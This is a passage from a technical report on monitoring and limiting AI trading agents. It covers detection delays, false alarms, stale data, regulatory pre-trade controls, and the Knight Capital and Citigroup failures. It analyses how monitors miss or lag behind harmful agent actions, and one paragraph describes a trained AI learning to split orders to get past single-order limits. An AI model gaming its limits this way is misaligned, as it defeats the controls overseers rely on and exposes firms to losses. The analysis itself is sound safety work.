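Temporal rules can also be enforced while the agent is generating its next action. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports 100% compliance on its benchmarks with this method. However, an agent can follow every rule and still do something harmful that the rules don't forbid.

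### Scores for unfamiliar conditions

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to handle cases the rules don't cover. It scores how much the AI's current inputs or behaviour differ from those in the validation data. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues explain in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that live data aren't labelled with the right answers, so the monitor can't measure the system's accuracy directly and needs a score as a substitute. In finance the right answers do arrive eventually, but for a loan that may take a year.

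A classic method is the Mahalanobis distance. From the validation data, the firm calculates the average of each input (together written *μ*) and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs move together. For new inputs *x*, the squared distance is:

> *d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

With two inputs measured in standard deviations from their averages, and a correlation of *ρ* between them, this becomes:

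> *d*² = (*x*₁² − 2*ρx*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

Suppose the inputs are the daily price moves of two bank shares with a correlation of 0.9. If both rise by 2 standard deviations, *d*² is 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2. If one rises by 2 and the other falls by 2, *d*² is 15.2/0.19, or 80. Separate limits on each share would treat these two days alike, but *d*² is much higher on the day the usual relationship broke down. If the moves follow a normal distribution, *d*² exceeds 9.2 on 1% of days, so the firm might set its alarm at 9.2.

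If the market enters a new regime in which both shares become twice as volatile, typical values of *d*² become four times as large, and the monitor flags about 32% of days instead of 1%. The score doesn't show whether the AI is coping well or badly on those days. It also gives no warning of a foolish decision on an ordinary day. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for comparing such detectors, lists the method's main limitation as sensitivity to the covariance estimate and to the assumed shape of the data. Market returns have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, so the 1% figure would probably be wrong even before the change of regime.

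Continually updating the baseline keeps it current, but can also lead the monitor to classify a slow deterioration in the AI's own behaviour as normal. *An Interpretable Generative Framework for Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Financial Time Series* (2026) notes that a forecasting model may gradually adapt to a lasting shift in the market, while a method with a fixed baseline continues to detect it.

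Another option is to keep separate baselines for calm and volatile markets. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) tests this because a single detector confuses days of manipulation with days that are merely volatile. One version of its detector falls back on the general model when a market state has too little training data, as a new regime does.

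Scores for the AI's behaviour have similar problems. Nandi and colleagues trained a detector on seven features of a trader's orders, such as the share the trader cancels, and set it to raise false alarms in at most 5% of the legitimate training sessions. In 500 new legitimate sessions, it raised 15 false alarms (3%). All 15 came from one large market maker's 100 sessions, a rate of 15%. So a monitor can meet its target on average and still interrupt one client much more often than the target allows.

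### Reacting before the limit

Even an accurate check is useless if its result comes too late. Suppose an agent with a $20 million exposure limit malfunctions and sends 100 orders a second, each for $50,000. Its exposure grows by $5 million a second and reaches the limit after four seconds. If a monitor polls the exposure every ten seconds, and one poll coincides with the start of the fault, the exposure is $50 million by the next poll. If a poll instead happens just before the exposure reaches the limit, it detects no breach, and the exposure is nearly $70 million by the next one.

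An earlier alarm can make up for slow polling, up to a point. In the worst case, exposure keeps growing for one full polling interval plus the time needed to stop the agent. The highest safe alarm level is therefore:

> alarm level = limit − growth rate × (polling interval + stopping time)

If stopping the agent takes half a second, the figures are:

| Polling interval | Worst exposure with the alarm at $20 million | Highest safe alarm level |
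|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | $23.0 million | $17.0 million |
| 1 second | $27.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 3 seconds | $37.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 10 seconds | $72.5 million | None |

With a three-second interval, the agent could use only an eighth of its limit before setting off the alarm. At ten seconds, no alarm level is low enough.

A check in the order's path avoids the problem, because no order goes out until it has passed. The check approves 400 orders and rejects the next one, however fast they arrive. American and European rules already require some pre-trade controls at this point. At 100 orders a second, a check that handles orders one at a time has 10 milliseconds for each. If it handles two at once, both may be checked against an exposure of $19.95 million and pass, which takes the total to $20.05 million. To prevent this, the check has to approve each order and reserve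 its amount in a single step.

In the recordings that Kekatos and colleagues studied, it would have mattered fairly often whether the monitor sat inside the execution path. For one model, GPT-4o, their general rules fired before the last harmful step in 52% of successful attacks, and only at that step in another 18%. A monitor outside the path would have been too late for those 18%. No rule fired in the remaining 30%.

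Some checks can't run in the decision path, usually because they are slow or need several readings. Sampling also disturbs the system less, so Goodloe's group at NASA designed its monitors to sample the system's state. However, a sampling monitor can miss a violation that starts and ends between two readings.

Noise in the readings causes a further delay. If each reading is only weak evidence that something has changed, the monitor has to collect many of them before it can raise an alarm with confidence. Nagaraj and Lee give a formula for the average delay:

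> delay = *T* × (½ + ln(1/*α*)/*D*)

Here *T* is the time between readings, *α* is the tolerated level of false alarms, and *D* measures how clearly one reading separates bad behaviour from good. In the example of a trading agent, *T* is 0.1 seconds, *α* is 0.001 and *D* is 0.2, so detection takes about 35 readings, or 3.5 seconds. This is soon enough, because the agent takes 20 seconds to drift to its limit and the controls stop it within 0.05 seconds. With a reading every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes.

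Under the formula, allowing fewer false alarms also means a longer delay. Reducing *α* from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the delay from 3.5 to 7 seconds. For the agent that reaches its limit in four seconds, detection would then come too late instead of barely in time. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration, and real values of *D* are hard to know in advance.

### How many alarms are real

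Firms do have good reason to want fewer false alarms. Suppose an AI takes 10,000 actions a day and one of them is unsafe. The monitor detects 99% of unsafe actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, which sounds accurate. On an average day, it produces:

- 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 real alarms
- 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100 false alarms

So only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If an employee spends five minutes on each, reviewing them takes more than eight hours a day, and she has to stay alert for the real one. If the monitor blocks whatever it flags, it stops 100 legitimate actions a day.

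Even if the monitor caught every unsafe action, only about 1% of its alarms would still be real, because nearly all of them come from safe actions. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make about half the alarms real. A second check on flagged actions can also help. If it keeps 99% of the real alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones, about one in six of the remaining alarms is real. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if they read the same data.

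The payee rule from the banking recordings is far from these rates. It fired on 24% of harmless runs, so 10,000 harmless payment tasks would trigger about 2,400 false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues consider their general rules suitable for sorting cases for human review, but not for blocking actions.

The calculation matters much less for an exact limit. A check for orders above $1 million fires only on those orders, but it can still stop a harmless order if the limit is too low or the monitor's data are wrong.

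### Stale and wrong data

A limit on a single action depends least on outside data, but it often needs a price. If the limit is $1 million and the monitor's price for a share is stuck at $50, an order for 20,000 shares passes because it appears to be worth $1 million. At the true price of $60, the order is worth $1.2 million.

The effect of a missing message on a history rule depends on which message it is. Without the latest quote, the monitor may reject a good order, which is a nuisance but fairly safe. If the report of another desk's purchase is missing, the exposure figure is too low and the monitor may pass an order that breaks the limit. Wrong time stamps can also let old prices through. If the price feed's clock runs 300 milliseconds fast, a quote that is 700 milliseconds old appears to be 400 milliseconds old and passes the freshness test. An old price also passes if a faulty feed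 keeps sending it with a new time stamp.

Distance scores don't detect a frozen price feed. When a feed freezes, every price move is zero, which is close to the average, so the Mahalanobis distance is near zero and the monitor rates the data as more normal than usual. A separate check that prices are still changing would catch this.

Data can also go stale between the AI's decision and its action. After an AI reads a supplier's record, but before it pays, someone may add a note to the record or withdraw the supplier's approval. Only the second change makes the payment unsafe. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change on a database for computer operations, such as deleting files and granting access. One check blocked the action if anything had changed, and it stopped all of the harmless actions. Another blocked the action only if the record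 itself had changed, and it still stopped 80% of the harmless ones. A third check tested the safety condition again in the same step as the action. It allowed every harmless action and blocked every unsafe action that its condition covered.

The test and the action had to happen in the same step. When the researchers made the change between a test and a separate action, 45.5% of actions were unsafe, the same percentage as with no test. The condition also has to cover every hazard. The researchers tried five hazards that their condition did not mention, and the test missed all five.

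The same study gives a reason not to take state data from the AI. One version of the check compared the record's current version number with the number the model reported reading. Models sometimes reported the wrong number, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe actions. No unsafe actions occurred when the surrounding software kept the number instead.

Adding monitors does little about wrong data if they all use the same source. Suppose each monitor's error has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The average of *N* monitors then has an error variance of *σ*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*). With a correlation of 0.5, ten monitors reduce the variance by only 45%, and no number of them can reduce it by more than half. Nagaraj and Lee describe the extreme case, in which every monitor of a trading agent reads the same market feed and a single false price makes them all wrong. Goodloe's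 group dealt with a similar problem in aircraft by using redundant sensors and majority voting, much like the two-out-of-four rule in reactors. A trading firm would need at least three independent price feeds to do the same, because with only two it couldn't tell which was wrong when they disagreed.

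## What limits already act on automated trading, and how have they failed?

American and European law has for years required stock trading firms to check orders against preset limits before they reach an exchange, whether a person or a program chose the order. Two of the best-documented failures, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, happened at firms that had many limits but no automatic limit on the total value of their orders.

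### The American and European rules

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. Most investors can reach an exchange only through a broker, so the rule makes brokers responsible for controlling that access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires a broker to maintain controls that limit its financial exposure, including exposure from clients who use its connection.

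The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) restates the two main pre-trade controls. The first must block orders that would take a client, or the firm as a whole, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The second must block erroneous orders, which include those with an unreasonable price or size, singly or over a short period, and those that look like duplicates. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

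The broker must also control the checks itself. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff let a broker hand specific regulatory checks to a client only if the client is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. An ordinary hedge fund therefore can't be the only one checking its AI trader's orders.

In the European Union, trading firms themselves must control their automated trading. The main text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which lawyers call RTS 6. It requires three kinds of controls because, according to its preamble, different risks need different controls. Article 15 covers pre-trade controls. Article 16 requires real-time monitoring that raises alerts about disorderly trading or a breach of the pre-trade limits. Article 17 requires post-trade controls that track the firm's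 market and credit risk. Article 12 also requires a kill switch.

Article 16 allows up to five seconds between an event and its alert. An agent whose exposure grows by $5 million a second would add $25 million in that time, so the alert can only back up the pre-trade check.

Britain kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, it applies together with a chapter of the handbook published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator. In June 2026, the government's legislation website listed Article 15 of the British version of RTS 6 as up to date. The FCA is consulting on minor changes until 6 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions*, these would remove short-selling flags from the records that RTS 6 requires and update cross-references.

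### What each limit can catch

| Control | What it does | An error it can stop | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders priced too far from a reference price | Selling a $50 share for $5 | Buying ten times too many shares at a normal price |
| Maximum order value | Blocks orders worth more than a set sum | One order for $10 million instead of $1 million | The same $10 million in twenty orders |
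| Maximum order volume | Blocks orders for too many shares or contracts | A sum of money typed into the quantity field | A modest number of very expensive shares |
| Message limit | Caps the orders, changes and cancellations a system sends in a given time | A loop that sends thousands of orders a second | A loop that runs slowly |
| Credit or capital limit | Blocks orders that would take total exposure over a threshold | Many small orders that add up | Buying high and selling low repeatedly, which keeps the position small |
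| Kill switch | Cancels open orders and stops new ones | Further damage from a known fault | Trades that have already happened |

How well a price collar works depends heavily on its reference price. Suppose a collar allows orders up to 5% above the last trade, and a faulty program keeps buying a $50 share. The program can pay up to $52.50 on its first order. If that order raises the price to $52.50, the program can pay about $55.13 on the next. After five such orders the share costs $63.81, up 28%, and the collar has not rejected any of them.

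A collar that also measures the rise over a period would stop this. *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet*, a list of codes from the FIX Trading Community, which maintains a standard format for order messages, describes the collars in Article 15 as covering both single orders and a set period.

Article 15 also requires a throttle that counts how often a strategy has run automatically. After a set number of runs, the trading system disables the strategy until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This works like a latched fallback, and nobody has to decide whether a particular order was wrong.

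Article 12 requires a firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. This is only part of what people usually mean by a kill switch, because cancelling orders doesn't stop a program from sending new ones. If a program's orders trade within a millisecond, few remain to cancel, so the firm also has to cut the program's connection to stop it.

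*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's securities markets authority (ESMA), allows firms to combine switches with procedures instead of relying on one button that cancels everything. The procedures can be gradual, to reduce the risk of disrupting the market. But ESMA expects a firm to be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset, at once with a single decision.

Exchanges run their own checks. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires them to cap the orders each member sends per second, apply pre-trade controls and manage volatility, for example with circuit breakers. American exchanges extended circuit breakers to single shares after the flash crash of May 2010. But an exchange sees only the orders sent to it, so it can't add up a firm's position across several markets.

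There is little public evidence on how well firms run these controls in normal times. In 2025, the FCA published a review of ten firms that trade with their own money. According to Mondaq's *FCA Findings Following UK Review Of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, all ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had not defined who was responsible for those controls. The review is a supervisor's judgement of a small group and does not report how often the controls fail.

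### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for retail investors' orders, and Knight had written new router code for it.

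The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight reused Power Peg's old activation flag to switch on the new code. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have sent child orders indefinitely if anything had activated it.

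Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When trading began on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

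Over about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 small retail orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares. A limit on the size of single orders would hardly have helped, because the trades averaged about 100 shares, which is a normal order size. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

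Knight's trades also affected other traders. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

From about 8:01 that morning, the same installation error affected a separate group of orders. In response, an internal system sent 97 automatic emails to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

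The unwanted trades went into a holding account at Knight, the 33 Account, which had a position limit of $2 million. If the position grew evenly to its final $6.65 billion, it passed that limit within a second. But Knight had not linked the account to any automatic control, so the router kept trading. The firm also had no overall capital threshold that could block orders.

At the market open, senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen called PMON. PMON did not show the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The holding account also mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the growing position came from.

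Even a generous automatic limit on the firm's total position could have greatly reduced the loss. If it had blocked further orders at $500 million, the router would have stopped after about three and a half minutes, assuming the same even pace, with 7.5% of the final position. If losses were proportional to the position, Knight would have lost about $35 million.

Instead, the technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg then handled new orders on those servers too, which made the problem worse. Rolling back is a common remedy for a bad release, but here the previous version contained the fault. In runtime-assurance terms, Knight's staff switched to a fallback that nobody had verified. Disconnecting the router would have been safer, but they had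 no guidance on when to do it.

The main design fault was the position of the checks. Knight had controls in its client interface, its order management system and its system for trading orders internally, but the router created the faulty orders after those checks. The SEC gives the example of a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The router did have a price cap, which blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the market price when the parent order arrived. However, the cap did not apply to orders that Knight had received before the open for the opening auction, including the 212 retail orders.

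Knight had the right kind of control in another trading group, where certain strategies shut down automatically if they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after a desk mistakenly used test data to quote live prices. It fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under the market access rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

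### Citigroup's London desk, May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field. The system therefore prepared to sell 58 million units of a share index at about $7,684 each, which produced a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.

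The trader then checked the basket's value on the screen. The system normally calculated this from the index's previous closing price, but the data feed that supplied the price was unavailable, so the system used −1 instead. Multiplying 58 million by −1 gave −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader checked only this one.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, but most concerned soft blocks, the only kind a trader can override. The soft block for baskets worth more than $100 million was triggered, but its message could not include the basket's value because of the same missing data. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once. A last box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

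The orders went to CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic trading system. The FCA's rounded figures show how much each stage stopped:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order management system stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| CitiSmart refused, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Four CitiSmart controls suspended, after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
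| No control had stopped by the time the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, which was 0.3% of the mistaken basket and 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trader's choice of algorithm, which was not a safety control, did much to limit the size of the sale. The algorithm divides an order into small pieces and trades them over the rest of the day, so the firm sold about $100 million a minute. An algorithm designed to trade as fast as possible would have left far less time to notice the mistake.

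The most important missing control was a hard block on the basket's total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022. That block would have cancelled the whole London basket. London had a hard block of $2 billion on each stock order, but 349 orders just below that limit would add up to nearly $700 billion. After the incident, the firm cut the limit per order to $250 million and added the $4 billion limit on the total. The new total limit is almost 70 times the intended sale, so catching smaller typing errors still depends on the soft blocks.

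The trading system also suspended a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the incident. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more and reduced the amount sold.

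The monitoring teams did not stop the sale either. The desk that normally watched the firm's own algorithmic orders had handed over to another team at 08:48 because of planned leave. That team received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. It was answering clients' questions about the falling market and checking newswires for the cause, and did not realise that Citigroup might be responsible.

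A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms. The second team emailed the first at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the sale ended.

The trader found the error at 09:07 by checking a separate risk system. It showed a fast-growing position of $800 million that would gain if shares fell, when it should have shown one of about $1.1 billion that would gain if they rose. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10.

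The typing error was only part of the cause, because the runtime layer also had two serious design faults. It relied on limits for each stock although the danger lay in the order's total value, and it let the order continue when it could not calculate that total. A single missing price disabled both the trader's check and the warning that should have caught the trader's mistake. A safer design would reject any basket it can't value, much as NASA's guidance recommends confirming that a monitor's inputs are valid.

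The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised how Citigroup tested its controls. The firm tested each system separately instead of following an order through all of them, which could have revealed gaps between systems. A 2018 internal audit of the Delta One business, which included the desk, tested 19 controls and found all of them operating effectively, though it judged the design of four inadequate. Such tests show whether existing controls work, but they can easily miss the absence of a necessary control.

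An earlier incident at the firm shows that blocking an order can also cause harm. In May 2018, a desk had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. The monitoring team noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two, and sent an order for 2 million shares with no limit on the price. Without the matching sale, the purchase drove up the closing price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

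The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million for the failures around the 2022 incident. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling early.

### Which faults would a learning system share?

Neither failure involved modern AI. Knight's router followed fixed code, and at Citigroup a conventional algorithm carried out a person's mistake. But several of the faults were in the runtime layer and would be just as dangerous if the primary controller were a learning system.

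An AI that decides how to split and route orders would have the same position in the order flow as Knight's router. If the firm checked only the instructions sent to the AI, it would miss every mistake the AI made afterwards. The missing price at Citigroup could also mislead an AI, which would have the same reason as the trader to approve the sale if it read −58,000,000 as the basket's value.

Installation errors can also happen with AI agents, and may be easier to make. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, written instructions and tools, which a firm may update separately. A server with old instructions could act differently from the rest, as Knight's eighth server did. Returning to an earlier model is safe only if the firm has checked that it still works with the current tools and limits.

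Faults in a neural network would probably be harder to diagnose. Engineers could have found Knight's fault by comparing the code on its eight servers. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, so there may be no faulty line of code to find while the market is open. This makes it more important to be able to disconnect the system before anyone understands what went wrong.

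A learning system may also learn to get around limits. If a firm trains an AI by rewarding completed trades, the AI may learn to split an order that a single-order limit would block into smaller orders that pass. Neither earlier case had this problem, because Power Peg could not adapt to a limit and the trader was not trying to get around one.

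## Which engineering principles carry over to markets, where stopping can itself cause losses?

If Knight's staff had disconnected the router after five minutes, they would have stopped the faulty trades but not the losses. Assuming its unwanted positions built up at an even pace, the firm would already have held about $740 million of them. Unlike a car that has braked to a stop, it would still have been at risk, because it would have had to trade out of those positions while prices kept moving.

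The engineering principles that concern a firm's own software carry over to trading with small changes: an independent monitor, explicit limits, complete mediation and a gradual reduction of authority. Engineers' assumptions about the surroundings hold up much less well, because there is no reliable model of a market, the environment is neither stable nor neutral, and there is often no safe state to retreat to.

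### What carries over

An independent monitor suits a trading AI, as it suits an aircraft, because it can check the system without being good at the system's job. A trading AI has to predict prices, while its monitor mostly adds up positions and compares the totals with limits.

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Example*, from a website about delegating work to AI, sketches a system in which one program chooses a portfolio that obeys the position limits and a second program checks the result before any order goes out. A different team writes and reviews the second program, so a bug in the first is less likely to reappear there. The design is an untested illustration, but it follows the same logic as the separate protection system in a nuclear reactor.

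Explicit limits carry over easily because positions and losses are already numbers. However, a fixed dollar limit on a position allows more risk when the position is harder to sell or prices are more volatile. A position that the firm could sell in one day last week may take two days to sell this week, with prices moving twice as fast. A limit on the cost of closing the position would adjust to these changes, but the monitor would then have to estimate volatility and trading volume, making it less simple.

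Complete mediation is also practical, since an order is a message and a firm can force every message through one gateway. It achieves less than it does for a robot, though. The rover in the corridor stayed still unless its motors received a command, whereas a portfolio can lose value all day without any order for the gateway to block. The monitor therefore has to keep checking the AI's existing positions even when the AI is idle.

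Reducing the AI's authority step by step may be more valuable in markets than in machinery, because the cost of a forced sale rises faster than its size. In the Delegation Risk Framework's design, a daily loss of $100,000 halves the AI's position sizes, and a loss of $300,000 stops it from opening new positions. At $500,000, the system sells everything over 30 minutes, and a person must review it before it restarts.

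The last step has two weaknesses. First, the design also sets $500,000 as the maximum daily loss, so the cost of selling comes on top of that maximum. Second, 30 minutes may be too short. The design allows a position of $10 million in one instrument. If trading is spread evenly through the day and the system keeps to 10% of the volume, it can sell that position in 30 minutes only if $1.3 billion of the instrument trades each day, since an American trading day has 13 half-hours. Only the most heavily traded shares reach that level.

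### How a sale moves the price

A large sale uses up the buyers at the current price and then has to attract others at lower prices. Traders therefore split it into many small orders. Researchers usually estimate the total price move with the square-root law:

> price move = *c* × *σ* × √(*Q*/*V*)

Here *Q* is the value of the shares sold, *V* is the value that normally trades in a day, *σ* is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price move), and *c* is a constant near 1. Selling a tenth of a day's volume moves the price by about a third of a typical day's move. Selling four times as much only doubles the price move, but the larger move applies to four times as many shares, so the total cost is eight times as high.

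The best evidence for the law comes from Tokyo, where the stock exchange gave researchers records that distinguish between trading accounts. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used nearly eight years of these records to estimate the exponent of *Q*/*V* in 2,299 samples, each covering one stock in one of two periods. The average was 0.489, and their simulations suggest that the difference from 0.5 results from limited data. The constant *c* is less settled, averaging 0.84 across stocks but 1.5 across individual traders.

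Evidence from American shares is thinner. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) found that the law fitted 178 days of trading in Apple shares much better than a straight line did. It estimated *c* at 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. These values are less certain than the Japanese ones because Vasaikar had to infer which anonymous orders belonged together.

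A fallback that sells only for safety reasons may still incur this cost. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports that the law still holds in Tokyo data when traders' identities are randomly shuffled, which suggests that the price responds to the orders themselves, not the reasons behind them.

### A fallback that has to sell $40 million

Suppose an AI has built up a position of *Q* = $40 million in one share. In normal conditions, *V* = $400 million of the share trades each day and its volatility is *σ* = 2% a day. The firm will accept a loss of at most $2 million on the position. Its fallback sells everything at an even pace, at 10% of the daily volume, which takes:

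> *T* = *Q*/(0.1*V*) = 40/40 = 1 day

The sale itself pushes the price down. With *c* = 1, this costs:

> exit cost = *σQ*√(*Q*/*V*) = 0.02 × $40m × √0.1 = $0.25 million

The price may also fall for unrelated reasons before the sale is complete. If the position stayed at *Q*, the standard deviation of its value over *T* days would be *σQ*√*T*. But it shrinks steadily, and after *t* days only *Q*(1 − *t*/*T*) is left. Adding up the variance over the whole sale gives:

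> ∫₀ᵀ *σ*²*Q*²(1 − *t*/*T*)² d*t* = *σ*²*Q*²*T*/3

The firm wants to be safe against a fall of three standard deviations, so it needs:

> price risk = 3*σQ*√(*T*/3) = 3 × 0.02 × $40m × √(1/3) = $1.39 million

The exit cost and the price risk total $1.64 million, so the fallback has to start selling before the position has lost $0.36 million of its $2 million budget. After that, the position is outside the recoverable set, even though most of the budget is unspent.

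A loss of $0.36 million is only 0.9% of the position, less than half of a typical day's move. If the price follows a random walk, a new position has about a 65% chance of losing that much at some point during its first day. Each false alarm would cost about $0.5 million in market impact, split about equally between selling $40 million of shares and buying them back, whereas a pilot loses only a few seconds when an F-16 pulls up unnecessarily.

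Now suppose bad news doubles the volatility to 4% a day and halves the volume to $200 million. The sale takes two days, the exit cost rises to $0.72 million, and the price risk rises to $3.92 million. The total is $4.63 million, so the position is unrecoverable even if it has not yet lost anything and the AI has not sent an order since the news. The fallback can still sell, but the firm can no longer expect it to keep the loss within $2 million.

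The only protection is to limit the position beforehand. Both costs grow with *Q*^1.5, so the largest position that the fallback can sell within a budget *B* is:

> *Q*_max = (*B*√*V* / 6.48*σ*)^(2/3), where 6.48 = 1 + 3/√0.3

This gives $45.7 million in the normal market and $22.8 million in the stressed one. The table shows how much each position can lose before the fallback must start.

| Position | Cost of exit plus price risk, normal market | Loss allowed first | Cost of exit plus price risk, stressed market | Loss allowed first |
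|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $0.20m | $1.80m | $0.58m | $1.42m |
| $20m | $0.58m | $1.42m | $1.64m | $0.36m |
| $22.8m | $0.71m | $1.29m | $2.00m | None |
| $40m | $1.64m | $0.36m | $4.63m | Already unrecoverable |

At $20 million, the position can fall 7.1% in the normal market before the fallback has to act, compared with 0.9% at $40 million. The smaller position also survives the change to a stressed market if the change itself costs no more than $0.36 million.

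Some of the simplifications make these figures too cautious. The formula applies the final price move to every share, although the fallback sells the first ones before most of the move. If the price falls along a square-root curve, the average move is two-thirds of the final one, and the exit cost is $0.17 million. The choice of *c* hardly affects the total, because most of it is price risk. Even with the traders' average of 1.5, the total would be only $1.77 million.

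Other simplifications make the figures too low. Three standard deviations cover all but about 1 in 700 outcomes if price moves follow a normal distribution, but real markets have more extreme days than that. The calculation also assumes that volatility and volume stay constant during the sale, and it ignores commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices.

The impact formula may not hold for a stressed sale. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) studied 7.7 million large orders in American shares from 2007 to 2010 and found that the square-root law holds fairly well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. The normal case is at the edge of this range, and the stressed case, at 20%, is outside it. Measured impact seemed to level off for the largest orders, but the researchers suspect this is because traders buy more when the price moves in their favour.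 The levelling off may therefore not apply to a fallback that has to sell and can't wait for a good price. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) adds that the law describes normal trading conditions and sales that are neither very fast nor very slow.

The formula contains no term for speed, so it implies that selling at 20% of the volume instead of 10% would cut the price risk to $0.98 million at no extra cost. It also implies that selling everything at once would be best, which is surely wrong. The 10% ceiling is a rule of thumb for staying within the range where evidence supports the law. Bucci and colleagues also found that the price responds to the combined orders of all traders, so the exit costs more if other firms are selling at the same time.

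### Bounds that physics supplies and markets don't

Engineers protect a guarantee against errors in their model by adding a margin for the worst disturbance, like the 2 cm a minute for the leaking valve. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) proves the same kind of result for a trading system. Suppose a disturbance never exceeds *w*, and the safety margin changes by at most *L* for each unit of disturbance. If the filter always keeps *L* × *w* in reserve, a system that starts safe stays safe.

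In a market, nobody knows *w*. A share can close at $50 and open the next morning at $35 after bad results, with no chance to trade in between. An owner can be certain only that the price won't fall below zero, and a firm that relied on this bound could hold no more than $2 million of shares with its $2 million budget. A short seller, who has sold borrowed shares and must buy them back later, has no bound at all, because the price can rise without limit. The cap of $45.7 million therefore depends on a judgement about how bad a fall the firm wants to survive.

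Even the ordinary risk is hard to measure in time. Suppose the monitor estimates volatility from the last 20 trading days, and volatility suddenly doubles from 2% to 4%. The estimate is only 2.1% after one day and 2.6% after five. With volume unchanged, the monitor would set the cap at $43.6 million after the first day instead of the correct $28.8 million. A shorter window reacts faster but produces more false alarms.

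The firm can avoid this delay by using stressed figures all the time. In the example, it would never hold more than $22.8 million, half of what the normal market allows. It would still have to choose how severe a stress to assume, and a market worse than that would again make the position unrecoverable.

### Do other traders exploit a predictable fallback?

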